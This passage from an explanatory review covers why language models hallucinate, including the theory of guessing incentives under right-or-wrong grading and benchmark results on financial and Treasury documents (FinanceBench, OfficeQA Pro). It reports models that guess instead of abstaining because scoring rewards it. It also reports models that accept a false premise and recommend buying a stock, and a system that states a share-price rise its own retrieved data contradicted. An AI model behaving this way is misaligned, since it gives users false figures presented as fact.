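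The inequality for judging statements also covers errors by models that represent a problem badly, because such models will misjudge many answers. Older language models that looked only at the previous two words could not use a sentence's opening "She" or "He" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. In a modern example from OpenAI's 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably found the one D.

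### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which removes the conflict between matching the training data and avoiding falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with probability p of being right gains p points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so even a wild guess raises its expected score.

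"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score such a reply lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can end up favouring models that guess without intending to.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a benchmark wants an answer only if the model's chance of being right is above some threshold t. It awards one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention, and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is

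p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p), which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as two points, which would set the threshold at two thirds, but the *Nature* version corrects it. AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point corresponds to t = 0.5.

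Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA to see the effect of stating the penalty for wrong answers. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this check made every model look worse, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 49% to 42%. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' results at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, abstaining was pointless, so the model used the comparison to choose the better of its two answers.

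The experiment shows that a change in scoring can change which method looks better. It doesn't show that selecting models with the new scoring would reduce hallucinations, though that seems likely. Even with the penalty stated, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

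Results for GPT-5-mini give stronger evidence that models sometimes abstain on questions they could rarely answer correctly. Without a stated scoring rule, it answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini, which rarely abstains, got 20.6% right. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions and only about 6 of them were right, so its lower score on ordinary accuracy had come from withholding answers that were mostly wrong.

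### Where the bound does not apply

A finished chatbot doesn't have to match its training data, so the theorem sets no minimum on its hallucination rate. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use in conversation.

Post-training seems to move models away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rates closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, but note that their proof uses a different kind of calibration. A model can lose calibration without becoming more truthful. For a poorly calibrated model, the theorem gives a low minimum error rate or none, but the actual rate can still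 be high.

The singleton bound doesn't cover the oracle condition either, because a model given a page that states a person's birthday doesn't need to have seen the date in training. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict a text it has been given, since a system could check each draft against the text and discard any that conflict with it. They add that OpenAI reported a greater reduction in these contradictions than in errors made without a source text.

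A model given the page may still misread it or miscount something on it. The inequality for judging statements applies to these errors, as it does to counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The minimum error rate then depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so it is lower for a model that reads better. The singleton rate can't explain any errors that remain in the oracle condition.

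Search is an intermediate case because it can supply some missing facts but not others, such as an unlisted birthday. The preprint points out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion without relying on calibration or training data. They treat a language model as a program that produces an output for every input, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with this function on at least one input.

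The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models of some kind and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. The table shows the first three steps for invented yes-or-no examples.

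| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth, as constructed | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. If the answers can be any text, Xu and colleagues can make each model wrong infinitely often. They define the true answer to the nth question so that it differs from the answers of the first n models. They also show that any single computable model fails on some computable truth function.

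The proof is valid, but it constructs the truth from the models' answers, whereas real facts, such as a person's birthday, don't depend on what a model says. The result rules out a model that would be right for every possible set of facts, but leaves open whether a model can be right about the actual world.

Xu and colleagues give some natural problems that are too hard for existing models. Listing every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet takes a number of steps that doubles each time n increases by one, so no model with a realistic time limit can finish the list for large n. The model can, however, say that it can't finish. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), another version of the argument, proposes asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating, and counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. That may be fair, but a model that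 refuses hasn't presented a falsehood as fact.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. They also state that their theorem about single models doesn't apply when a model receives outside knowledge about the truth, for example from a database or a search engine. By their account, the theorem therefore sets no lower bound on hallucination in the oracle condition.

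The argument also does not give a rate, because infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many questions, and no user would ever notice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the construction and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow from it. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem, but also proves that suitable training methods and enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired.

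The second result doesn't guarantee that any real dataset is large enough. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate is a rough measure of how far a dataset falls short. It can stay high as the data grow, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once is the same at any dataset size.

### The claim that the architecture is at fault

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject OpenAI's explanation for a different reason. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer has to continue any text it receives, and it works with associations between words, not with the things the words refer to. Where its training data are sparse, it fills the gap with something plausible. In their view, it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, so rewarding it for abstaining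 cannot teach it when to abstain.

Much of this is compatible with the proof by Kalai and colleagues, which also traces errors to facts that the training data don't cover. Ackermann and Emanuilov object to the argument about grading and hardly discuss the statistical one. They accept that incentives can reduce guessing. The remaining dispute is over whether a transformer can recognise the questions it should decline.

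The evidence suggests that a model can decline to answer when it doesn't know, though imperfectly. "I don't know" is itself a continuation of a text, so having to produce words doesn't force a model to produce false ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, declines by default unless a name seems familiar. GPT-5-mini was rarely right when it had to answer instead of abstaining, so its abstentions were informative too. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this a learned pattern of language without awareness of ignorance. That may be so, but abstaining mostly on questions the model would get wrong still prevents hallucinations.

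Their own evidence comes from a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answer against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the answer fails. This differs from the oracle condition, in which the model gets the evidence before it answers. The system gave no false answers to questions about American rivers and about philosophers. Without the check, the model still gave false answers, even after prompting or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) had given it the option to abstain.

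Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. Their experiments show that such a check is sufficient in two subjects with a reliable database, which is roughly what one would expect when answers are compared with a list of correct ones. The experiments don't show that the check is necessary, because better training might succeed where some prompts and some fine-tuning failed. OpenAI's imagined system of a database, a calculator and "I don't know" works in much the same way, and both systems have to decline any question their databases don't cover.

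## FinanceBench questions with and without the evidence

The lower bound on recall errors doesn't cover a model that has the relevant page, so only experiments can show how many errors remain in the oracle condition. Company accounts suit such an experiment because the right figure usually appears in a public document or can be calculated from figures that do. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on the same 150 questions with no documents, with search results, with a whole document, and with the exact pages that contain the evidence.

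### The questions and the five set-ups

FinanceBench contains 10,231 questions about 40 companies whose shares trade in the United States. The answers come from public filings, mostly annual reports. For each question, annotators with a background in finance recorded the answer, the supporting text and its page number. Some answers are a single figure, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022 ($63,078 million). About two thirds of the questions that Islam and colleagues classified require calculating or comparing figures, such as PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization as a percentage of its revenue. The researchers intended the questions to be straightforward, as a minimum standard for models that work with financial documents.

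The sample of 150 has 50 general questions that an analyst might ask about any company, 50 that annotators wrote for a particular filing, and 50 about financial metrics that a program generated from templates. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They received information in five ways:

- Closed-book: the model gets only the question.
- Shared index: a search program compares the question with passages from all 360 filings and gives the model those closest in meaning.
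- One index per filing: the program searches only the filing that the question is about.
- Whole filing: the model gets the filing itself, cut off after 95,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) if it is too long.
- Oracle: the model gets the full text of the pages that the annotators marked as evidence. For the template questions, it gets the financial statements needed for the calculation.

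Not every model ran in every set-up. In the whole-filing and oracle-page set-ups, Islam and colleagues also tried putting the question before the text instead of after it. The 16 resulting configurations produced 2,400 answers, and a member of the research team marked each one by hand as right, wrong or refused. The markers accepted small rounding differences and answers in billions instead of millions, but they marked an answer wrong if its reasoning contradicted the reference evidence, even when the final figure was right.

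### More wrong answers and a lower error rate

The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's results with the text placed before the question. The counts come from Islam and colleagues, and the rates follow from the formulas given earlier. (The paper prints 126 closed-book refusals, but the totals for that row and that column both require 131.)

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts | Failure-to-abstain rate |
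|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 14 | 5 | 131 | 3.3% | 26.3% | 3.7% |
| Shared index | 29 | 20 | 101 | 13.3% | 40.8% | 16.5% |
| One index per filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 11.3% | 18.5% | 22.7% |
| Whole filing | 118 | 26 | 6 | 17.3% | 18.1% | 81.3% |
| Oracle | 128 | 22 | 0 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 100% |

With the evidence, GPT-4-Turbo gave more than four times as many wrong answers as it did from memory, but a smaller share of the answers it gave were wrong (14.7% compared with 26.3%).

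Both changes happened because the model stopped refusing to answer. It attempted only 19 questions from memory but all 150 with the evidence. With those 131 additional answers, the number of right answers rose by 114 and the number of wrong ones by 17, so errors made up about 13% of the increase. The error rate among attempts fell because that share is below the 26.3% error rate from memory.

The increase in wrong answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two conditions were equally prone to wrong answers, a difference this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time, no matter how many questions were answered wrongly in both. The fall in the error rate is much less certain because the closed-book rate is based on 19 answers. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 12% to 49%, which includes the oracle rate.

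Whether the evidence helped also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Adding 114 right answers and 17 wrong ones raises the total score unless a wrong answer loses more than 6.7 times what a right answer gains. Search with the shared index added 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones to the closed-book totals, so it would have brought no improvement under AA-Omniscience's scoring, where a wrong answer loses one point.

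The three set-ups between closed-book and oracle help to show where the failures occurred. Limiting the search to the correct filing raised the number of right answers from 29 to 75, which suggests that the shared index often returned passages from the wrong filings. Supplying the whole filing raised the number to 118, so the search had also missed passages within the correct filing. Supplying only the evidence pages added just ten more. By Xia's ratio, the shared index, the single-filing search and the whole filing recovered 13%, 54% and 91% of the gap between the closed-book and oracle scores.

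Islam and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system failed on 81% of the questions. That figure is for the shared index, and 101 of the 121 failures were refusals. Llama 2 also got 29 questions right with the shared index, but it mostly hallucinated when the search failed, giving 104 wrong answers and only 17 refusals.

### The errors that remained with the evidence

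With 22 errors in 150 questions, the oracle figure has a wide margin of uncertainty. For an observed share p among n questions, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 22/150, the interval runs from 9.9% to 21.2%. It accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for marking errors or for differences between this sample and the full benchmark, where template questions are far more common.

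The order of the prompt also affected accuracy. Putting the question before the oracle pages raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 85% to 89%, or about six questions. With whole filings, the same change cut its accuracy from 78% to 25%, and Claude 2's from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the question after thousands of tokens of text. Both versions of the prompt contained the same filing, so having the evidence in the input didn't ensure that the model used it.

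Islam and colleagues don't sort the 22 oracle errors by cause, but they describe the kinds of error they found across all the configurations. Some calculations were wrong, by anything from a small margin to several orders of magnitude. Some answers included invented legal information or got the direction of an effect wrong, such as reporting a fall in sales when sales had grown. Others didn't address the question. Islam and colleagues use "hallucination" for wrong answers that look coherent and well justified, sometimes with pages of working, and they consider these the hardest to catch.

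Some of the oracle errors may come from reference answers that are open to dispute. For example, whether a company is "capital-intensive" depends on which figures an analyst considers. The markers accepted reasonable alternatives to the reference answers, which should have limited this problem.

### Why supplied text lowers abstention

Answering instead of refusing was appropriate once GPT-4-Turbo had the evidence. But a model may also refuse less often when it has documents that don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues examined this by separating questions by whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer them.

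They call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer in the text to be true, so a person or a model can apply it without knowing the reference answer.

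Joren and colleagues tested models on 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time, and 500 each from Musique and the similar HotpotQA. The models received up to 6,000 tokens of text, and a grading model sorted their replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. Providing documents lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate only from 34.4% to 31.2%, a much smaller drop than those described earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

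They suggest this happens because any supplied text makes a model more confident. The overall abstention rates can't establish this, because they combine questions that could be answered from the documents with questions that couldn't. A smaller test used the 115 cases that people had labelled, and separated the 63 with sufficient text from the 52 without it.

| | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
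|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

All three models abstained much more often when the text was insufficient, so they detected many of the gaps. Still, Gemini gave wrong answers to 21 of the 52 questions, and Claude to 19. Joren and colleagues made these cases difficult by including closely related information, such as passages that mention the person in the question but not the fact it asks for. A model may treat such a passage as evidence. There are no closed-book results for the same questions, so we can't tell how many of these wrong answers would have been abstentions without the text.

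Claude gave only two wrong answers when the text was sufficient, so incomplete text accounts for nearly all of its errors. Gemini gave nine, or 14.3%, close to GPT-4-Turbo's 14.7% on the FinanceBench oracle pages. The questions differ and both samples are small, but both models gave some wrong answers even when the text was sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that some of these errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts or do arithmetic, and others because the reference answer conflicted with the supplied text. They couldn't determine the cause in many cases.

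Supplied text doesn't always reduce abstention. With documents, the small open model Mistral 7B abstained less often on Musique (11.8%, compared with 29.8% without them) but slightly more often on HotpotQA (9.2%, compared with 7.6%).

Making a model abstain whenever the text is insufficient would also remove right answers. On the three main question sets, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text, because they knew the missing fact, inferred it or guessed well. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own confidence, and had the model abstain when the combined score was low. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this increased the share of their answers that were right by 2–10%.

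Training was less successful. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. Its abstention rate on Musique fell from 11.8% to 1.2% when they chose the 400 at random, and to 2.2% when they chose examples with insufficient text. A model trained without any "I don't know" answers never abstained.

### Financial questions in 2026

Newer models do better on the same 150 FinanceBench questions. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the evidence pages, and it answered 94% correctly. The remaining 6% is nine questions (confidence interval 3.2% to 11.0%). That 6% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's 14.7%, because Suresh and colleagues report only correct answers, so some of the nine may be refusals. They also graded answers with both a model and manual review, and the questions and answers have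 been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Searching now works nearly as well as having the right pages. In the system that Suresh and colleagues built at Microsoft, the model chooses its own searches, looks for terms within a document and opens selected parts. GPT-5-mini answered 92% of questions correctly this way, only three questions fewer than when it was given the evidence pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 91.8% with the same tools, while a conventional system with a single search reached 24.2%. The Microsoft system used about 115,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 for a single search. It also searched only 84 filings, whereas the shared index of 2023 covered 360.

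#### Better searches and fewer refusals

GPT-4-Turbo replaced refusals with both right and wrong answers, and a 2026 experiment had a very similar result. For *FinRCA-Bench*, Ghawate (2026) created artificial company records in which some payments, invoices and bank entries don't match. The model has to name the cause from a list of 15 faults, or decide that nothing is wrong. Ghawate gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same 439 cases with two kinds of search. The first looked for records similar in meaning to the case and found less than 1% of the required records on average. The second followed recorded links, for example from an invoice to its payment, and found 78%.

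| | Right | Wrong | Withheld an answer | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 9 | 0 | 428 | 2 |
| Search by recorded links | 318 | 64 | 46 | 11 |

Wrong answers, calculated here from the other counts, rose from none to 14.6% of all cases. Like GPT-4-Turbo, the model rarely answered without evidence and made most of its errors when it had evidence. The better search was still worthwhile because it added 309 right answers.

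Ghawate also separates retrieval failures from reasoning failures. With the second search, the model gave a wrong answer or none in 110 cases. The search had missed some of the required evidence in 95 of them and found all of it in 15. Failures with complete evidence were few partly because the search found everything in only 79 cases. The model failed in 19% of those cases and in 27% of the 349 with incomplete evidence, so complete evidence came with only a moderately lower failure rate. The benchmark's definition of complete evidence may be stricter than necessary, as Ghawate acknowledges, because the model found the right cause in 254 cases that didn't meet it.

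#### Choosing the relevant figures

A model can also have too much evidence. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about large Nasdaq-listed companies. Some questions required both accounting figures and share-price data. In one condition, models received a full set of precomputed indicators, along with passages from company filings where relevant. In the oracle condition, they received only the indicators that experts had selected for the question. Neither condition included the reference answer.

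All seven models scored higher in the oracle condition. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 4.69 to 4.88 and the open model Llama 4 Scout from 3.53 to 4.19. Selecting the relevant figures was therefore part of the difficulty, especially for weaker models. Each score averages a grading model's ratings for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, so the gap between a score and 5 isn't a hallucination rate.

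A question can also contain a false premise. Agrawal and colleagues asked four leading models whether a fall in Nvidia's share price in July 2025 was an opportunity to buy. The price hadn't fallen that month, but three of the four accepted the premise and recommended buying.

#### Answers that contradict retrieved evidence

Real requests to financial assistants often have no single correct answer, so in *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual statements in replies to 230 such requests. They tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that gives it tools. An auditing model first looked for support for each statement in the record of what the system had retrieved and calculated, then checked the statement against outside sources where necessary. A statement counted as a hallucination only if the record didn't support it and other evidence refuted it. An error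 copied from a faulty source didn't count, so the rate leaves out some false statements.

Between 0.03% and 2.38% of statements were hallucinations, depending on the system. Because each reply contains many statements, the share of replies with at least one hallucination was much higher, from 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 47.0% for the worst system. The average share across all systems rose from 12.2% on the simplest requests to 19.6% on the most complex.

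These systems did their own searching, so they may have made many of their errors because they never found the evidence. But when asked about the toy company Pop Mart, a system running the Chinese model Kimi K3 retrieved figures showing that the share price had fallen by about 17% since the start of the year, and still reported a rise of 16.6%. Islam and colleagues had also found answers in 2023 that got the size of a change nearly right but its direction wrong.

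## Calculations from government tables in OfficeQA Pro

GPT-4-Turbo answered about one in seven FinanceBench questions wrongly when it had the evidence pages. OfficeQA Pro, which the data software company Databricks released in March 2026, is a harder test. In its original experiments, the best system failed on a third of the questions when it had the evidence pages, even though models had improved greatly since 2023.

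*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) presents 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, the official reports on federal finances. The Treasury published them monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The bulletins fill 89,000 pages and contain more than 26 million numbers, many of them in tables with several layers of headings. Those from before 1996 are scans of printed pages. One question requires finding the straight line that best fits federal income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. Most questions (62%) need more than basic arithmetic, and 22% also need a figure from outside the bulletins, such as a historical exchange rate.

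### Choosing and scoring the questions

Annotators wrote the questions by hand from the bulletins. Databricks then removed those that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, including one about the interest rates implied by Treasury bond yields in December 1995. This left 246 questions, the full OfficeQA set. Two agents (models that can search, run programs and work through many steps) then attempted all 246. OfficeQA Pro consists of the 133 questions that remained after excluding the 113 that both agents answered correctly.

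The first filter partly explains the low scores from memory. The second kept only questions that at least one strong agent had already failed, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary questions about government accounts.

Almost all the answers (99%) are numbers, and a program marks them. For a reference answer y and a model's answer ŷ, it calculates

relative error = |ŷ − y| / |y| × 100%

and accepts the answer if the error is within a chosen tolerance. With a reference answer of 543 million, 543.1 million is about 0.02% too high, so it is right at a tolerance of 0.1% and wrong at 0.0%. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also report results at 1% and 5%, but their main scores use 0.0%. Every score below does too, unless the text gives another tolerance.

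### Accuracy from memory, from the corpus and from the right pages

The table shows the share of the 133 questions that each model answered correctly. The model gives a single reply in the first two rows and the last, and works as an agent in the others. "PDF" means the original documents, and "parsed" means text that a Databricks program extracted from them. Every row except the first includes web search, because some questions need outside figures.

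| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 2.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Web search | 3.0% | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Whole corpus, PDF | 48.1% | 36.1% | 18.0% |
| Whole corpus, parsed | 54.1% | 56.4% | 29.3% |
| Oracle pages, PDF | 60.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% |
| Oracle pages, parsed | 66.9% | 65.4% | 46.6% |
| Oracle pages, parsed, single reply | 57.1% | 65.4% | 56.4% |

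From memory, no model got more than three questions right, though 17–24% of their answers were within 5% of the reference. Web search raised GPT-5.4's total from one right answer to 15, but the other two models got only four.

Finding the right pages was a large part of the task. With PDFs, giving the agents the oracle pages raised their average from 34.1% to 51.6%. Even with those pages in parsed form, the best agent got 44 of the 133 questions wrong or left them unanswered (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 42%).

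The remaining error also depends on the software around the model. Given the same parsed pages, Gemini answered 56.4% of questions correctly in a single reply and 46.6% as an agent, while Claude did better as an agent than in a single reply.

People also find the questions hard. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave 30 questions from the full set to three annotators who had helped to write the benchmark, none of whom saw a question they had written or reviewed. With the oracle pages as PDFs, the annotators averaged 51.1% and took 19 minutes per question, while the three agents averaged 71.1% in about five minutes. The annotators' most common mistake was choosing a closely related figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also made typing errors and gave answers in the wrong unit.

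### What better parsing added

All the agents read the PDFs with text-recognition programs instead of their models' own vision. These programs misread figures in old scans and misaligned the columns of complicated tables. Databricks' parser, which turns a page into text and tables that a model can search, avoided many but not all of these errors.

The abstract of *OfficeQA Pro* gives the benefit of parsing as an average relative gain of 16.1%. This is the average for the oracle pages, where the three agents gained 9.9%, 19.2% and 19.2%, although the abstract gives it directly after the results for the whole corpus. On the whole corpus, the average relative gain was about 44%, or 12.5 percentage points. Parsing helps more there, probably because an agent can't find a table by searching for its title if the program has garbled the title.

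For GPT-5.4, parsing mattered more than finding the pages. Starting from PDFs of the whole corpus, parsed text added 20 points to its score and the oracle pages then added nine. For Claude, parsing added six points and the oracle pages 13. (The order affects the split. If GPT-5.4 gets the oracle pages first, they add 19 points and parsing adds 11.)

Databricks sells the parser, so it has an interest in this result. It also compared the parser with two others, using an agent it designed and the same three models. The average scores were 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source program Docling and 31.1% with the commercial service unstructured.io. The choice of questions didn't obviously favour Databricks. The agents that sorted the easy questions from the hard ones used text from its parser, so the Pro set leaves out many questions on which that text worked well.

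The first release of the benchmark, in December 2025, already showed this effect. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* reports that parsing raised GPT-5.1's score on the full set by 32.4 points, to about 70%, when the model had the oracle pages and no tools. Claude Opus 4.5 gained only four points. GPT-5.1 had the right pages in its input even before parsing, but more than half of its failures disappeared when it received the same pages as text.

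### One question from page to answer

One Pro question compares US spending on national defence in 1940 and 1953. It asks for the sum of the monthly figures in each calendar year, corrected for inflation with the consumer price index, and then for the difference between the two sums. The natural reading is that the 1940 sum has to be converted into 1953 dollars:

difference = |1953 sum − 1940 sum × (1953 price index / 1940 price index)|

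An agent first has to find two bulletins with the monthly figures. The annual totals in these tables are for fiscal years, which then ran from July to June, so the agent can't copy a total. It has to read 24 monthly figures, add them in two groups of 12, look up the price index online, convert, subtract and round.

The next table shows how different mistakes would change the answer. Its figures are invented: $44,000 million for 1953, $2,600 million for 1940, and a rise in prices by a factor of 1.9 between those years. The correct answer, in millions of dollars, is then 44,000 − 2,600 × 1.9 = 39,060.

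| Mistake | Answer | Relative error | Smallest tolerance that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1953 month from a superseded edition, 2 too low | 39,058 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| A 1940 month misread as 608 instead of 508 | 38,870 | 0.49% | 1% |
| The factor of 1.9 rounded to 2 before multiplying | 38,800 | 0.67% | 1% |
| A fiscal-year total of 1,600 used for 1940 | 40,960 | 4.9% | 5% |
| No correction for inflation | 41,400 | 6.0% | none |
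| Right amount, but in billions | 39.06 | 99.9% | none |

The size of an error is a poor guide to its cause. A system that never checks for revised figures could do well at a tolerance of 0.1%, while one that gets only the unit wrong would fail at any of the tolerances. With a looser tolerance, more answers count as correct despite mistakes, as long as those mistakes have a small effect on the particular calculation.

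Each of these mistakes resembles one from the real tests. Databricks describes the misreading of 508 as 608 and an agent that added up five years of government debt holdings from the June 2010 bulletin when the September issue had revised them. The agent's total was wrong by $21 million, a tiny fraction of a sum in the trillions. Another agent, calculating budget deficits, mistakenly used fiscal-year figures for eight of the years, and its answer was 31.6% off. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found two wrong figures, for July 1941 and May 1942, in a parsed table of monthly spending from 1940 to 1943. Agents also rounded intermediate results and used the sample variance formula where the question required the population one.

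### Which of these errors are hallucinations

The benchmark reports only the percentage of correct answers, so refusals and unfinished replies count the same as wrong numbers. The percentage of questions a model didn't get right is therefore an upper limit on how often it gave a wrong answer, and this limit is sometimes much higher than the true rate. With web search, Claude Opus 4.6 got 3% right, which puts the limit at 97%. But it ran out of room for output before giving a final answer to about 80% of the questions, so it stated a wrong number for at most about 17%.

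Answering from memory, the models refused only 10–15% of the questions and answered more than 80% wrongly. The prompt encouraged this by requiring an answer every time and stating that a reply without one would fail, whereas AA-Omniscience's prompt favours abstaining. These results therefore don't show how often the same models would guess if they were free to abstain.

Under the broad definition, any wrong number that a model presents as fact is a hallucination, whatever caused it. The narrower definitions separate cases that OfficeQA Pro combines. If a parser changes 508 to 608 and the model adds up the parsed figures correctly, its answer is false but agrees with the text it received, so Bang and colleagues would not call it an intrinsic hallucination. They would if the model made the same mistake while reading an image of the page, because its answer would then contradict its source.

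A superseded figure was once the official number, so reporting it as current resembles the example of the model that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host. A model that reports a fiscal-year total as a calendar-year total is using a real number from a real page, but the page doesn't support the claim. If the model uses the wrong formula or rounds too early, every figure it took from the documents may still be right. "Miscalculation" describes that error better than "hallucination", though the user still gets a false number with no warning.

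Invented figures seem to be uncommon once a model has the right pages in readable form. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors by agents with parsed oracle pages to imprecise final answers and to wrong formulas on the harder statistical questions. Agents also took figures from the wrong row or column, or found a wrong historical value on the web. The parsed text left out charts, so agents lacked the evidence for the few questions about charts even in the oracle condition. Without counts for these categories, we can't calculate a hallucination rate.

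Repeating a question and taking the most common answer helped only modestly, and it helped the stronger agents least because they tended to give the same answer each time. Checking for disagreement between attempts, which can signal that a model is guessing, would therefore miss many of the stronger agents' errors.

### The 15 disputed reference answers

Some answers counted as errors may be right. In *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* (July 2026), Bozhinov reported that a document-analysis system from the company Parsewise, which had to search the whole corpus, answered 78 of the 133 questions correctly (58.65%), one more than Claude Fable 5. Bozhinov also said that the system's answers to 15 other questions were better than the official answers, because later bulletins had revised the figures on which the official answers were based. Counting these 15 as correct would raise the score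 to 93 out of 133, or 69.92%.

The claim is plausible. Databricks told agents to use the latest revision unless a question specified a date or document, and Bozhinov says some revisions appeared more than ten years after the original figures. Databricks' checks could easily have missed these revisions. In the first check, a second annotator answered each question from the pages the first had used, which can't reveal a revision printed elsewhere. In the second, reviewers looked at questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers. But agents often stop at the first plausible figure, so they may all have settled on the same outdated one.

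The revised score is still not a fair measure of the system. All 15 corrections favour Parsewise, as would happen if it looked for outdated answers only where the official answer differed from its own. Official answers that it matched could be outdated too. Other systems may also have given some of the 15 revised answers without receiving credit.

Parsewise nevertheless advertises an error rate 29% lower than the next-best system's. That figure appears to come from comparing Parsewise's error rate after the corrections (30.1%) with Claude Fable 5's before them (42.1%). When both are scored against the official answers, Parsewise's error rate is 41.4% and Claude Fable 5's is 42.1%, a difference of one question.

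Databricks has not publicly confirmed or rejected the corrections. Bozhinov wrote that Parsewise was working with Databricks to verify them and would update the post afterwards. By mid-November 2026, the post still described this as unfinished. Databricks has corrected the benchmark before, revising some questions between the first release and the March paper and adopting suggestions from users of the code-sharing site GitHub.

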